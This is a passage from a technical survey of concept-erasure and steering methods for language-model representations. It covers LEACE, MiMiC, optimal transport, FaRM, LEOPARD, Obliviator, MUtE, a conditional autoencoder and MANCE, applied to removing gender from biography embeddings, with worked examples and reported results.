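| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 0.5) |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SPLINCE | (2x₂, x₂) | (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 0.5) |

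SPLINCE keeps the whole task covariance but changes the vectors more on average than LEACE does. The two methods make the same edit only if the gender and task directions are at right angles after whitening. All three edits leave vectors that depend on x₂ alone, so a linear classifier retrained without any penalty on large weights would make the same predictions from each. A frozen classifier's predictions would generally differ between edits, because it would apply its old weights to different vectors.

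Linear erasure can remove a lot of task information when gender and occupation are closely linked. Holstege and colleagues built versions of the biographies dataset in which the only task was to distinguish professors from everyone else. In the most skewed version, 90% of the men but only 10% of the women were professors. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design.

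Fitting SPLINCE requires a task label as well as a gender label for each training text, though applying it to a new biography requires neither. Anyone training an occupation classifier already has the occupation labels. But the edit is specific to that task, so an organisation that publishes vectors for others to use would need a new SPLINCE fit, with new labels, for each purpose, whereas it could apply LEACE once.

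More classes also put more conditions on the edit. With 28 occupations, it must keep up to 27 independent directions fixed, which leaves less freedom to keep the overall change small. If the gender direction lies within the space those directions span, no solution exists, because the edit cannot both remove and preserve it. In a language-model task with 40 professions, SPLINCE did worse as the researchers applied it to more layers, which they suspect was due to the number of labels.

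Keeping the task information can also reintroduce gender differences within each occupation. Suppose that 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and that the proportions are reversed for men. Consider a linear score for "nurse" that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons of either gender. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2, but linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. Equalising them while keeping nurses one point above surgeons within each gender requires scoring men 0.6 points higher than women in the same occupation. A linear probe trained only on nurses could then detect gender, and the score would favour male nurses.

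He and colleagues prove that, for a two-class task correlated with the attribute, any edit that equalises the group means and keeps the class means apart leaves the attribute linearly detectable within at least one class. This applies to SPLINCE because it preserves the difference between the classes exactly. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, applies the LEACE formula to the differences between groups within each class and allows the overall group means to differ. This resembles training INLP's gender classifiers on one occupation at a time, but it needs no rounds of training. TC-LEACE removes at most two directions for two classes, and the same method would remove up to 28 for 28 occupations.

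### Differences in spread and shape

Groups with equal means can still differ in every other respect. A linear edit applies the same matrix P to every representation, so it turns a group's covariance Σ_g into P Σ_g Pᵀ. If the women's and men's covariances differed before the edit, they will usually still differ afterwards, except along the directions that P removed.

In the running example, only x₂ remains, and its mean is zero for both groups. But suppose every woman's x₂ is either 0.5 or −0.5, and every man's is about 1.32 or −1.32. The overall variance is still 1, as the covariance matrix requires. No single cut-off separates the groups well, but a probe that squares x₂ identifies everyone's gender correctly.

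Real vectors contain such differences. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment on single words, a small neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP. INLP's many extra rounds therefore protected no better against a nonlinear probe than mean projection, which only subtracts averages. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues report that neural networks and another kind of nonlinear classifier recovered gender with more than 90% accuracy after R-LACE. *TaCo* (2023) compares erasure methods on the biographies, using vectors from four language models, and likewise finds that LEACE and R-LACE hide gender from linear models but not from neural networks.

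## Moving one group's representations to match another's

Linear erasure applies the same matrix to every vector, whereas steering moves only one group's vectors, for example by shifting the men's to where the women's lie. The term "steering" comes from text generation, where researchers move a language model's internal vectors to change what it writes. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, use toxic text to explain the difference. Erasing toxicity could leave a model unable to distinguish toxic text from harmless text, and the model might then write more toxic text. Steering instead moves the toxic vectors towards the harmless ones.

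The methods in their paper are affine, meaning that they multiply a vector by a matrix W and add a fixed vector b:

s(x) = Wx + b for the source group, which moves

s(x) = x for the target group, which stays where it is

For the biographies, the men were the source group and the women were the target group. Preliminary experiments suggested that swapping the two made little difference.

### Mean matching

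The simplest requirement is that the source group's mean, μ_S, ends up at the target group's mean, μ_T. By the theorem in the LEACE paper, equal means are enough for linear guardedness. Many edits would achieve this, including one that moves every source vector to the single point μ_T and destroys all the other information. To find the edit that changes the vectors least, set b = μ_T − Wμ_S, which makes the means equal for any W. The average squared change in the source group is then

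E‖s(x) − x‖² = E‖(W − I)(x − μ_S)‖² + ‖μ_T − μ_S‖²

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The second term doesn't depend on W. The first term can't be negative, and it is zero when W = I. The smallest edit is therefore a plain shift:

s(x) = x + (μ_T − μ_S)

Mean matching moves one group's representations so that their mean equals another group's. Practitioners were already using it to steer language models when Singh and colleagues proved that it is the smallest affine edit that does this.

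A neural network could not equalise the means with a smaller average squared change either. Any edit that equalises them, linear or not, must change the representations by μ_T − μ_S on average, and the average squared change is at least the square of that average.

Moving only one group changes the representations more on average than moving both. In the two-dimensional example used for linear erasure, the group means are 2 apart, so mean matching has an average squared change of 4 in the source group and 2 across both groups. Shifting both groups to the overall mean lowers that average to 1, but it leaves every vector somewhere between the two original groups, whereas mean matching leaves the target group's vectors unchanged.

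### MiMiC

Mean matching moves a cloud of points without changing its shape, so any difference in spread remains. The second method in the paper, MiMiC ("Minimally Modified Counterfactuals"), also requires the source group's covariance to equal the target group's after the edit:

W Σ_S Wᵀ = Σ_T

The smallest edit that meets both requirements is

W = Σ_S^{−1/2} (Σ_S^{1/2} Σ_T Σ_S^{1/2})^{1/2} Σ_S^{−1/2}

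b = μ_T − Wμ_S

Every matrix that satisfies the covariance requirement has the form W = Σ_T^{1/2} Q Σ_S^{−1/2}, where Q is a rotation or reflection. Reading from the right, W whitens the source group's cloud, turns it, and then gives it the target group's spread. A whitened cloud is equally wide in every direction, so turning it doesn't affect the final covariance. It does affect how far the points travel, because the average squared change is

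‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + tr(Σ_S) + tr(Σ_T) − 2 tr(WΣ_S)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which for a covariance matrix is the total variance. Only the last term depends on Q. Choosing the Q that maximizes tr(WΣ_S) gives the formula for MiMiC.

In one dimension, the only choice is whether to reverse the order of the points. Suppose the source group has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target group has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Mean matching adds 3 to every point, while MiMiC halves each point and then adds 3. The last column of the table shows an edit that also reverses the order.

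| | Mean matching: x + 3 | MiMiC: x/2 + 3 | Reversed: −x/2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 goes to | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 goes to | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 goes to | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation after the edit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared change | 9 | 10 | 18 |

The point at 2 is one standard deviation above its group's mean. MiMiC moves it to 4, one standard deviation above the target group's mean, while mean matching moves it to 5, two standard deviations above. If both groups are Gaussian, about 32% of the mean-matched points lie more than 2 units from the target group's mean, compared with about 5% of the target group's own points. A nonlinear probe could use that difference to detect the group.

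The reversed edit meets both of MiMiC's requirements but has a larger average squared change. The requirements alone therefore do not determine W, and minimising the change matters, contrary to what Singh and colleagues say in their proof. Their formula is still correct.

MiMiC requires estimates of both groups' covariance matrices, and the source group's must be invertible. For the language model Llama2-7b, the researchers first compressed the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 768. Without compression, each covariance matrix would have had about 8.4 million distinct entries.

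### The link to optimal transport

Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, describe the distributions as two piles of sand and a transport plan as instructions for turning one pile into the other. When the cost is squared distance and the source distribution has a density, there is exactly one optimal plan, and it sends each point to a single destination. In one dimension, this plan keeps the points in order.

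Knott and Smith derived MiMiC's formula in 1984 as the optimal transport plan between two Gaussian distributions. If the two covariances are equal, W becomes the identity matrix and the plan is mean matching, as *One Vector or Many?* (2026) points out.

MiMiC equalises the means and covariances of any two groups, but if the groups aren't Gaussian, their distributions can still differ in other ways. For example, one group's vectors might form several clusters while the other's form a single cloud. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a method for such cases. It divides each set of vectors into clusters, treats each cluster as Gaussian, and moves every vector by a weighted average of the maps between clusters.

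### Deciding which vectors to move

Unlike LEACE, mean matching and MiMiC require each subject's gender. Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict gender, and moved the vectors it assigned to the source group. The network was 96.8% accurate on held-out biographies. A linear predictor might work just as well, since a linear probe reached 99.3% accuracy on BERT's vectors in the R-LACE study.

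Misrouting leaves a man's vector unchanged if the network classifies him as a woman, and moves a woman's vector away from the other women's if the network classifies her as a man. In the one-dimensional example, a member of the target group at that group's mean of 3 would move to 6 under mean matching and to 4.5 under MiMiC.

A good predictor is unlikely to make many mistakes on such typical vectors. Most of its errors should involve vectors that resemble the other group's, and these may do less harm. For example, if a member of the target group lies at 0, the source group's mean, and is mistaken for a source member, mean matching and MiMiC both move it to 3, the target group's mean. Still, the groups' means and covariances are no longer guaranteed to match exactly, because the map was fitted to the true groups but applied to the predicted ones.

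Errors can matter more if the method moves each group towards the other. Saillenfest tested this kind of swap on artificial two-dimensional data with 2,000 points per group. The misrouted points moved in roughly the opposite direction from the correct one. A probe still did no better than chance after the corresponding erasure edit.

### Bias by neighbours

Linear guardedness doesn't prevent vectors from clustering by gender. A biography's nearest neighbours may still mostly describe people of the same gender, a problem known as "bias by neighbours". Singh and colleagues define its expected value as the difference between two average squared distances, one between two source-group members and the other between a source-group member and a target-group member.

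They prove that this difference is zero after MiMiC. For two independent vectors x and y, the average squared distance is

E‖x − y‖² = tr(Σ_x) + tr(Σ_y) + ‖μ_x − μ_y‖²

After MiMiC, both groups have mean μ_T and covariance Σ_T, so the average squared distance between two representations is 2 tr(Σ_T), both within the moved group and between the groups. In the one-dimensional example, the within-group and between-group averages are 8 and 14 before any edit, 8 and 5 after mean matching, and both 2 after MiMiC.

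The result holds for any distribution, but it only concerns averages over all pairs. Equal means and equal total variances would be enough for it to hold, and MiMiC provides more than that. Two groups could meet these conditions and still form many small single-gender clusters. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still encode bias.

They therefore looked at the neighbours directly. For each of 1,000 random biographies, they found the vectors that pointed in the most similar directions and counted how many shared the subject's gender. After MiMiC, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours did, and mean matching was less effective. Because 52% of the biographies are about men, a man's neighbours would match by chance 52% of the time and a woman's 48%. The average chance level is therefore close to 50%, though the researchers give it as 52%. The result after MiMiC is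 near chance, but a little clustering may remain.

### Separate targets for each occupation

Mean matching and MiMiC apply one map to a whole group, which can cause problems when women and men hold jobs in different proportions. In the earlier "nurse" score example, women average 0.8 and men 0.2 because more of the women are nurses. If the scores vary equally in both groups, both methods would move the women to the men's mean by subtracting 0.6 from each woman's score. Female nurses would then average 0.4 and male nurses 1, although both averaged 1 before the edit.

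Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, instead compute a target mean and covariance for each combination of occupation and gender. They aim for an "ideal" distribution, on which the best classifier treats the groups equally no matter how different kinds of mistake are weighted. Equal treatment here can mean equal true positive rates.

To turn this into a usable condition, they assume that the vectors for each combination of occupation k and gender g are Gaussian, with mean μ_{k,g} and covariance Σ_{k,g}. Let q_{k,g} be that combination's share of the data. They prove that the most accurate classifier has equal TPRs if, for every pair of occupations j and k, these three quantities are the same for women and men:

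- Σ_{k,g}^{−1/2} (μ_{k,g} − μ_{j,g}), the distance between the occupations relative to the group's own spread;
- Σ_{k,g}^{1/2} Σ_{j,g}^{−1} Σ_{k,g}^{1/2}, which compares the spreads of the two occupations;
- q_{k,g} / q_{j,g}, the ratio of their sizes.

Gender can still be easy to predict from representations that meet these conditions. Suppose there are equally many nurses and surgeons of each gender. On some scale, female nurses average 0 and female surgeons 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while male nurses average 10 and male surgeons 12, with a standard deviation of 1. In both groups the occupations are two standard deviations apart, so a classifier that uses a cut-off of 2 for women and 11 for men correctly classifies 84% of each occupation in each group. But the proof assumes that the classifier is given each person's gender, and in this example no single cut-off would work for both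 groups.

The method looks for the ideal distribution that is closest to the real one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the biographies, Sharma and colleagues simplify the search by treating each number in the vector separately:

1. Take the occupation with the smallest TPR gap as a reference, and let γ be the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations in it.
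2. For every other occupation, find the closest new means and standard deviations for which the two groups' standard deviations, and their distances from the reference occupation, also have the ratio γ.
3. Move each vector with a map for its own occupation and gender, x′ = μ̃ + (σ̃/σ)(x − μ), where μ̃ and σ̃ are the new mean and standard deviation.
4. Weight the biographies so that the mix of occupations is the same for women and men.

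Unlike MiMiC, this procedure changes both groups. For example, if γ is 1 and an occupation has as many women as men, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, both standard deviations become about 1.26. On the biographies, the researchers report that the edit reduces TPR gaps and that, for many occupations, the resulting gaps are comparable to MiMiC's.

The Gaussian assumption matters more here than for MiMiC, which equalises means and covariances whether or not the data are Gaussian. The proof that the best classifier has equal TPRs depends on the assumption, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussians may not fit real data. Treating each number separately also ignores correlations between the numbers, but this is hard to avoid when occupations are small. Bias in Bios has only about 140 female rappers, too few to estimate an invertible covariance for 768 numbers.

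The maps also depend on the occupation, which the classifier is meant to predict. Applying them to a new biography would require guessing the occupation first, and a wrong guess would move the vector towards the wrong target.

### What makes a moved vector counterfactual

Matching two distributions can't show that a moved vector is the one a person's biography would have produced if their gender were different, though the name MiMiC suggests this. If both groups in the one-dimensional example are Gaussian, MiMiC and the reversed edit both turn the source distribution into exactly the target distribution, but MiMiC moves the point 2 to 4 while the reversed edit leaves it at 2. More data would not show which answer is right, because nobody appears in the data as both a woman and a man.

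This doesn't matter much if the aim is only to make two groups' vectors look alike to a retrained classifier. It matters more when someone uses the moved vector to explain a decision about one person, or adds it to the training data as that person's counterpart.

De Lara and colleagues point out that infinitely many pairings can match the same two distributions, including one that pairs each woman with a random man. They prefer optimal transport because it pairs people who are similar. They also prove that optimal transport gives the true counterfactuals under some causal models, including those in which the effects of gender and all other influences add up. If the other influences are also independent of gender, changing a person's gender shifts every vector by the same amount, and mean matching is correct.

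That independence is unrealistic for the biographies because the women and men have different jobs. Making the women's vectors match the men's exactly would make some nurses look like surgeons, but changing only a person's gender shouldn't change their job. Simai and colleagues make the same independence assumption for their neural method, which also converts vectors from one gender to the other. They call the assumption idealised and say that, without it, a method can't both erase the attribute perfectly and preserve everything else.

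*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) sets out a causal model for a related method. The method splits each vector into x∥, the part along the line between the group means, and x⊥, the part that remains after mean projection. It keeps x⊥ and replaces x∥ with a value predicted from x⊥ by a linear regression fitted only to the target group.

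The model defines a counterfactual in three steps, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One infers the random influences behind the observed vector, changes the gender, and recomputes the vector. Lemberger and Saillenfest show that their regression gives the average result of this procedure under these assumptions:

- Gender affects x∥ but not x⊥, so x⊥ has the same distribution for women and men.
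- The vectors in each group are Gaussian, which makes the average of x∥ a linear function of x⊥.
- The groups are equally large.
- The random influences on x∥ are separate for each gender.

The last assumption has a large effect. Suppose x⊥ doesn't help to predict x∥, and x∥ behaves like the one-dimensional example. If a person's random influence stays the same when their gender is changed, someone one standard deviation above the source mean will be one above the target mean, so 2 becomes 4, as under MiMiC. If the influences are separate, a person's original position doesn't help to predict the new one, and the expected value is 3 for everyone. Lemberger and Saillenfest choose separate influences because they see no reason why the way people write texts would tie the two positions together so exactly.

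The first assumption conflicts with evidence that nonlinear probes can still detect gender after mean projection. They could not do this if x⊥ had the same distribution for both groups.

Lemberger and Saillenfest compared their estimated counterfactuals with true ones, which they made by changing words such as "Heidi" and "her" to "Hugh" and "him" in short texts built from templates. A classifier trained on balanced data to choose among five moods gave the estimated and true counterfactuals the same label 82.7% of the time. Agreement fell to 71.8% when 80% of the joyful training texts and 20% of the others were about women.

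Their figures also show that, with the skewed training data, the estimated vectors were on average no better than the unedited ones. The mood probabilities for the estimated vectors differed from those for the true counterfactuals by an average total variation distance of 0.237, compared with 0.225 for the unedited vectors. The researchers find that the estimated effects of changing gender track the real ones closely if they keep only the two-thirds of texts with the smallest errors, but identifying those texts requires the true counterfactuals.

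They also used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect of the meal. Turning a negative comment about the food into a positive one raised the predicted rating by 1.83 stars with the real rewrites and 2.15 with the estimated vectors. For service, the figures were 1.36 and 2.02. The biographies have no equally good check, because swapping names and pronouns leaves other details that correlate with gender unchanged.

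## Nonlinear erasure and how it works

Linear erasure gives every group (each gender, for example) the same mean vector but may leave differences that a neural network can detect. The goal of nonlinear erasure is to give every group the same distribution of vectors, so that no classifier can predict the group better than by guessing. A useful edit must also keep as much other information as possible. Ideally, someone could recover the original vector exactly from the edited vector and the person's group.

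In the two-dimensional example used for linear erasure, every woman's x₂ is 0.5 or −0.5 and every man's is about 1.32 or −1.32. A linear edit multiplies both groups' values by the same number, so it can't remove this difference without deleting x₂. A nonlinear edit can replace each value with its sign, 1 or −1. Both groups then have the same distribution, and anyone who knows a person's gender can still recover x₂. Representations in real models have hundreds of dimensions and no obvious solution, so nonlinear methods have to search for one.

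### Adversarial training

Early methods trained two networks against each other. An adversary learns to predict the protected attribute from an encoder's vectors. The encoder learns a task, such as predicting sentiment, while making the adversary's predictions worse. It minimises

task loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ is the weight given to erasure.

Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training on tweets in 2018. The adversary's accuracy fell close to chance, but a new classifier trained on the final vectors could still recover the attribute. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing the information.

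Adversarial networks are also hard to train and need a target task (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022, *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*). Most later methods replace the adversary with a formula that measures how much the groups differ.

### Spreading each group out: FaRM and KRaM

FaRM, the method in the 2022 paper, uses the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision. If Z has n rows, each a vector of d numbers, and ε is the precision, the function is

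R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZᵀZ)

The determinant, det, is large when the vectors spread evenly in many directions. Let R_groups(Z) be the average of this function over the groups, weighted by their size. FaRM trains a neural network to maximise

R_groups(Z) + R(Z)

It also puts all the edited vectors on a sphere, so the network can't raise the score by making them longer. The first term spreads each group across the sphere, and the second keeps the whole set of vectors varied. If every group fills the sphere evenly, the groups overlap.

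However, the score depends only on ZᵀZ, which doesn't fully describe a distribution. Suppose the vectors are two-dimensional, with half the women at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), and half the men at (−1, 0) and half at (0, −1). Each group and the whole set have the highest possible score, but a straight line separates the women from the men. The highest score therefore doesn't guarantee even linear erasure, although FaRM removes most of the gender information from real biographies.

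If the target task is known, FaRM maximises a different score:

−classification loss + λ (R_groups(Z) − R(Z))

The minus sign before R(Z) keeps the whole set compact while each group spreads out, which pushes the groups together. This version trains BERT itself rather than editing its finished vectors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi found that, without the classification loss, the vectors collapsed into a small space and lost most of their information.

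KRaM (2023) extends FaRM with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. Like FaRM, it pushes apart vectors that share an attribute value. According to Saillenfest and Lemberger, both methods also suit continuous attributes, which their own method, LEOPARD, can't erase.

### Matching distributions with a projection: LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger worry that nonlinear edits such as FaRM's may damage unrelated information. Their method, LEOPARD, therefore only deletes directions from the representation, as mean projection does, but it chooses them by comparing the groups' whole distributions.

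The comparison uses a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = average k between two women + average k between two men − 2 × average k between a woman and a man

With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example with x₂, the groups have the same mean, but their squared MMD with σ = 1 is 0.80 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.42.

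LEOPARD writes its projection as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and adjusts U to minimise

MMD² + γ ‖UᵀU − I‖²

The second term keeps the columns close to length 1 and at right angles to one another. After training, LEOPARD replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection. It works better if an orthogonal version of LEACE first removes the difference between the means, because MMD doesn't target that difference specifically.

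The user chooses r, the number of dimensions to keep. For BERT's vectors and r = 50, U has 38,400 entries, far fewer than the weights in FaRM's networks. But a projection can't reshape a distribution. In the example, LEOPARD would have to delete x₂ entirely, while the sign function keeps part of it. This limitation also affects real data. When LEOPARD reduced the 300-dimensional vectors for the DIAL tweets to 15 dimensions, a probe still identified dialect with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

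### Kernel dependence: Obliviator

Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This measures whether texts with similar vectors also tend to have the same attribute value. One makes a table K of the similarities between all pairs of vectors and a table L that contains 1 for each pair with the same gender and 0 for the others. After subtracting averages so that every row and column of each table sums to zero, one multiplies the matching entries and averages the results:

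HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

H is the matrix that subtracts the averages. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and gender are independent.

For two groups and the same kernel on the vectors, HSIC equals the squared MMD times a constant, which is one eighth if the groups are the same size. LEOPARD and Obliviator therefore measure erasure in essentially the same way, but Obliviator can reshape the vectors as well as delete directions. With a dot product instead of the Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when Σ_XZ is zero, which is the condition for linear guardedness.

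Earlier kernel methods computed many nonlinear features of each vector and then applied linear erasure to the features. Akbari and colleagues point out that this only stops classifiers that are linear in those features, and that another nonlinear function of the same features may still reveal the attribute. Obliviator instead reduces the HSIC between gender and the finished vectors. It repeats two steps:

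1. Train a network that lowers the HSIC between its output and gender. The network also tries to keep a high HSIC between its output and the original vectors, the previous round's vectors and, if available, the occupation labels.
2. Find functions of the output that are strongly related to the information it should keep but have no covariance with gender. Their values become the vectors for the next round.

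Training in several rounds helps because the goals conflict, and a single round could easily settle on a poor compromise. The second step makes useful information easier for the next network to extract. It also sets the length of the final vectors, so they may not fit a frozen classifier built for inputs of 768 numbers.

The original vectors are useful even when occupation labels are available. HSIC combines many relationships into one total, so training can sacrifice a weak but useful relationship to improve that total. A relationship that looks weak in the occupation labels may be stronger in the original vectors.

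Simai and colleagues object that HSIC is a poor measure of how much information an edit preserves. Halving every number in a vector loses no information, because doubling them restores the original, but it can change the HSIC between the edited and original vectors. Normalising the vectors reduces this problem but doesn't fully solve it. The objection doesn't apply to using HSIC for erasure, where the target is an HSIC of zero.

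### A separate map for each group: MUtE

FaRM, LEOPARD and Obliviator search for one function that hides the attribute. MUtE, which Saillenfest introduced in autumn 2026, instead fits one map for each group. Both maps lead to a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent of one another and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method has four steps:

1. A classifier predicts the person's gender from the vector, which determines the map to use.
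2. MUtE rotates all the vectors in the same way.
3. It reshapes each coordinate separately for each group, by finding a value's percentile within the group and replacing it with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with new rotations.

If both groups in the earlier one-dimensional example are Gaussian, a source member at 2 and a target member at 4 are each at about the 84th percentile of their group. MUtE moves both to the same value, 1.

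Reshaping the coordinates one at a time can't remove relationships between them. For example, two coordinates could each be Gaussian but always have the same sign. Rotation mixes the coordinates, so the next round of reshaping can change the relationship. MUtE aligns the rotation with the main directions of each group's cloud in turn. Other researchers published this procedure in 2011. Without misrouting, each round moves a group closer to the standard Gaussian.

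Because the maps are reversible, MUtE can also produce counterfactual representations by applying the source group's map and then the inverse of the target group's map. In one dimension, this takes 2 to 1 and then to 4, the same result as MiMiC.

Many other pairs of maps would erase gender equally well but, like the reversed edit, would give different counterfactuals. Saillenfest prefers maps that mostly shift one group's representations onto the other's, because language models often encode an attribute as a shift in one direction. MUtE's first round encourages such maps by moving each group's median to zero in every coordinate.

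The convergence result assumes that the classifier always predicts the right group. If it mistakes a man for a woman, MUtE uses the women's percentiles to edit his vector. Such errors can prevent the groups from reaching the standard Gaussian. Saillenfest's upper bound on the damage in each round grows with the error rate and the number of dimensions. To keep this bound finite, MUtE keeps the estimated probability of every interval of values above zero.

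MUtE stops when a probe does no better on validation data than always guessing the larger group. For the biographies, this took 70 rounds. A weak probe could stop the process too early, which may help explain why occupation predictions from MUtE's vectors still revealed some information about gender.

### The conditional autoencoder

The method of Simai and colleagues, also from autumn 2026, uses one encoder for both groups. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that turns a vector into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the vector from the code. In their conditional version, the decoder also receives the gender label, so the code doesn't need to contain gender. For a vector x with gender c, encoder e and decoder d, training minimises

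average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ × HSIC(e(x), c)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, which protects the other information. The second penalises any remaining dependence between the code and gender. The method scales every code to length 1 before computing HSIC, because the encoder could otherwise lower HSIC by shrinking the codes. Training needs gender labels, but not occupation labels or an adversary.

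For erasure, the occupation classifier takes the code directly as input. For a counterfactual, the decoder takes the code and the other gender label and produces a new vector of the original length.

Once trained, the encoder doesn't need the person's gender as input. The only gender label required is the one the decoder should produce, so one could decode every biography as male without first identifying which subjects are women.

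### The autoencoder's guarantee

The theorem for this method describes each vector X as a combination of the attribute C, here gender, and everything else, U. It assumes that X determines both, that U is independent of C, and that all the variables are discrete. Let Z be the code. If the decoder reconstructs every vector perfectly from the code and the true gender, and the code is exactly independent of gender, then

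I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and H(X | C) is the uncertainty that remains about the vector once gender is known. I(X; Z) is mutual information, the amount of information the code contains about the vector. No other code that is a function of X and independent of gender can contain more.

The proof is short. For any such code,

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

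The last term is the uncertainty about the vector that remains once both the code and gender are known. It can't be negative, and it is zero when reconstruction is perfect. The second equality in the theorem holds because X and U determine each other once gender is known, and knowing gender doesn't reduce the uncertainty about U.

The theorem proves that if the edited representation is exactly independent of gender, perfect reconstruction keeps as much information as possible. It assumes this independence, so it doesn't prove that training removes gender.

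That information may still be useless to an occupation classifier. Suppose again that there are equally many women and men, that 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and that the proportions are reversed for men. Suppose also that the vectors record only gender and occupation. A code could use A for female nurses and male surgeons, and B for female surgeons and male nurses. In both groups 80% of people have code A, so the code is independent of gender. The decoder also receives the gender, so it can reconstruct every vector perfectly.

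But half the people with each code are nurses, so a classifier that sees only the code can't predict occupation better than chance. Decoding a female nurse's code as male would also change her occupation to surgeon. A trained network may well avoid such a code, but perfect reconstruction and exact independence don't rule it out.

If 80% of both groups were nurses, code A would have to mean "nurse" for everyone. Simai and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove that changing the gender label gives the true counterfactual. Besides the theorem's assumptions, the proof requires that every rearrangement of the possible values of U changes their probabilities. A Gaussian fails this condition because it is the same when reversed, which is also why MiMiC and the reversed edit could both match the target group.

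To see what happens when U and C are related, Simai and colleagues simulated vectors built from three random numbers and an attribute with four values. They varied how strongly the attribute depended on the first number. A probe's accuracy stayed near chance throughout. The code lost more of the first number as the dependence grew, but it preserved the other two almost perfectly. The average squared error of the counterfactuals rose from 0.011 with no dependence to 0.206 at the maximum, well below the 1.54 for unedited vectors. A frozen classifier assigned every counterfactual to the intended group at every level of dependence, so its predictions didn't reveal the growing error.

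The simulation is encouraging, but only one of its three numbers was related to the attribute, and gender may be related to much more of the biographies' content.

The two training conditions also hold only approximately. On the DIAL tweets, Simai and colleagues tested whether the code's HSIC with dialect was higher than it would be by chance. They found no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, they found dependence in 13 of 20 samples for the mention task and 10 of 20 for sentiment. A code independent of dialect would show dependence in about 1 of 20 samples. The remaining dependence is much weaker than in BERT's original vectors.

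The paper proves that a small reconstruction error means a small loss of information about U, provided that small changes in the vector can't correspond to large changes in U. It gives no similar bound on how much gender information remains when independence is imperfect.

### Keeping edits close to natural vectors: MANCE

An edit can also damage information that nobody thought to protect. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, suggest that real vectors lie near a thin, curved surface within the larger space, called a manifold. Their hypothesis is that edits along this surface preserve other information better than edits that leave it. MANCE applies the idea in four steps:

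1. Train a neural probe to predict the attribute, and find the direction in which a small change to each vector would most affect the prediction.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors. Keep only the part of the direction that lies along the neighbours' main directions of variation, and give more weight to those in which they vary most.
3. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, but move the vector by no more than 10% of its average distance to the neighbours.
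4. Repeat for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. The edited vectors keep their original length, unlike Obliviator's.

The main test had 119 settings. In 39 of them, the researchers erased gender from biographies, or sycophancy or safety from other texts, using vectors from 13 language models. The other 80 used photographs of faces. For each setting, they set a fixed limit on how far accuracy on other attributes could fall and reported the lowest leakage within that limit. Leakage is how far the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the larger group. The table gives each method's average leakage over the text settings where it stayed within the limit, with the number of those settings in brackets.

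| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | Leakage, 5-point budget |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 of 39) | 18.6 (39 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38 of 39) | 13.7 (39 of 39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39 of 39) | 4.0 (39 of 39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35 of 39) | 1.8 (39 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33 of 39) | 0.0 (38 of 39) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20 of 39) | 10.0 (32 of 39) |

MANCE++ left less leakage than Obliviator, though at the 1-point budget its average excludes six settings. Obliviator's figures are also uncertain, because another table in the paper shows it within that budget in only 13 of the 39 settings.

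The advantage was clearest for gender, where the information to protect was occupation. With a 5-point budget, MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance for 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so for none. For sycophancy, linear erasure was enough. In the photographs, MANCE++ met the 1-point budget for 19 of 40 attributes and Obliviator for two when the attributes to protect were those most correlated with the erased one.

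These results probably overstate how well the iterative methods work, because Avitan and colleagues chose the best round for each budget using the same test data they reported results on. Their probe also had only 128 hidden units and trained for only 200 steps, so a stronger one might find more leakage.

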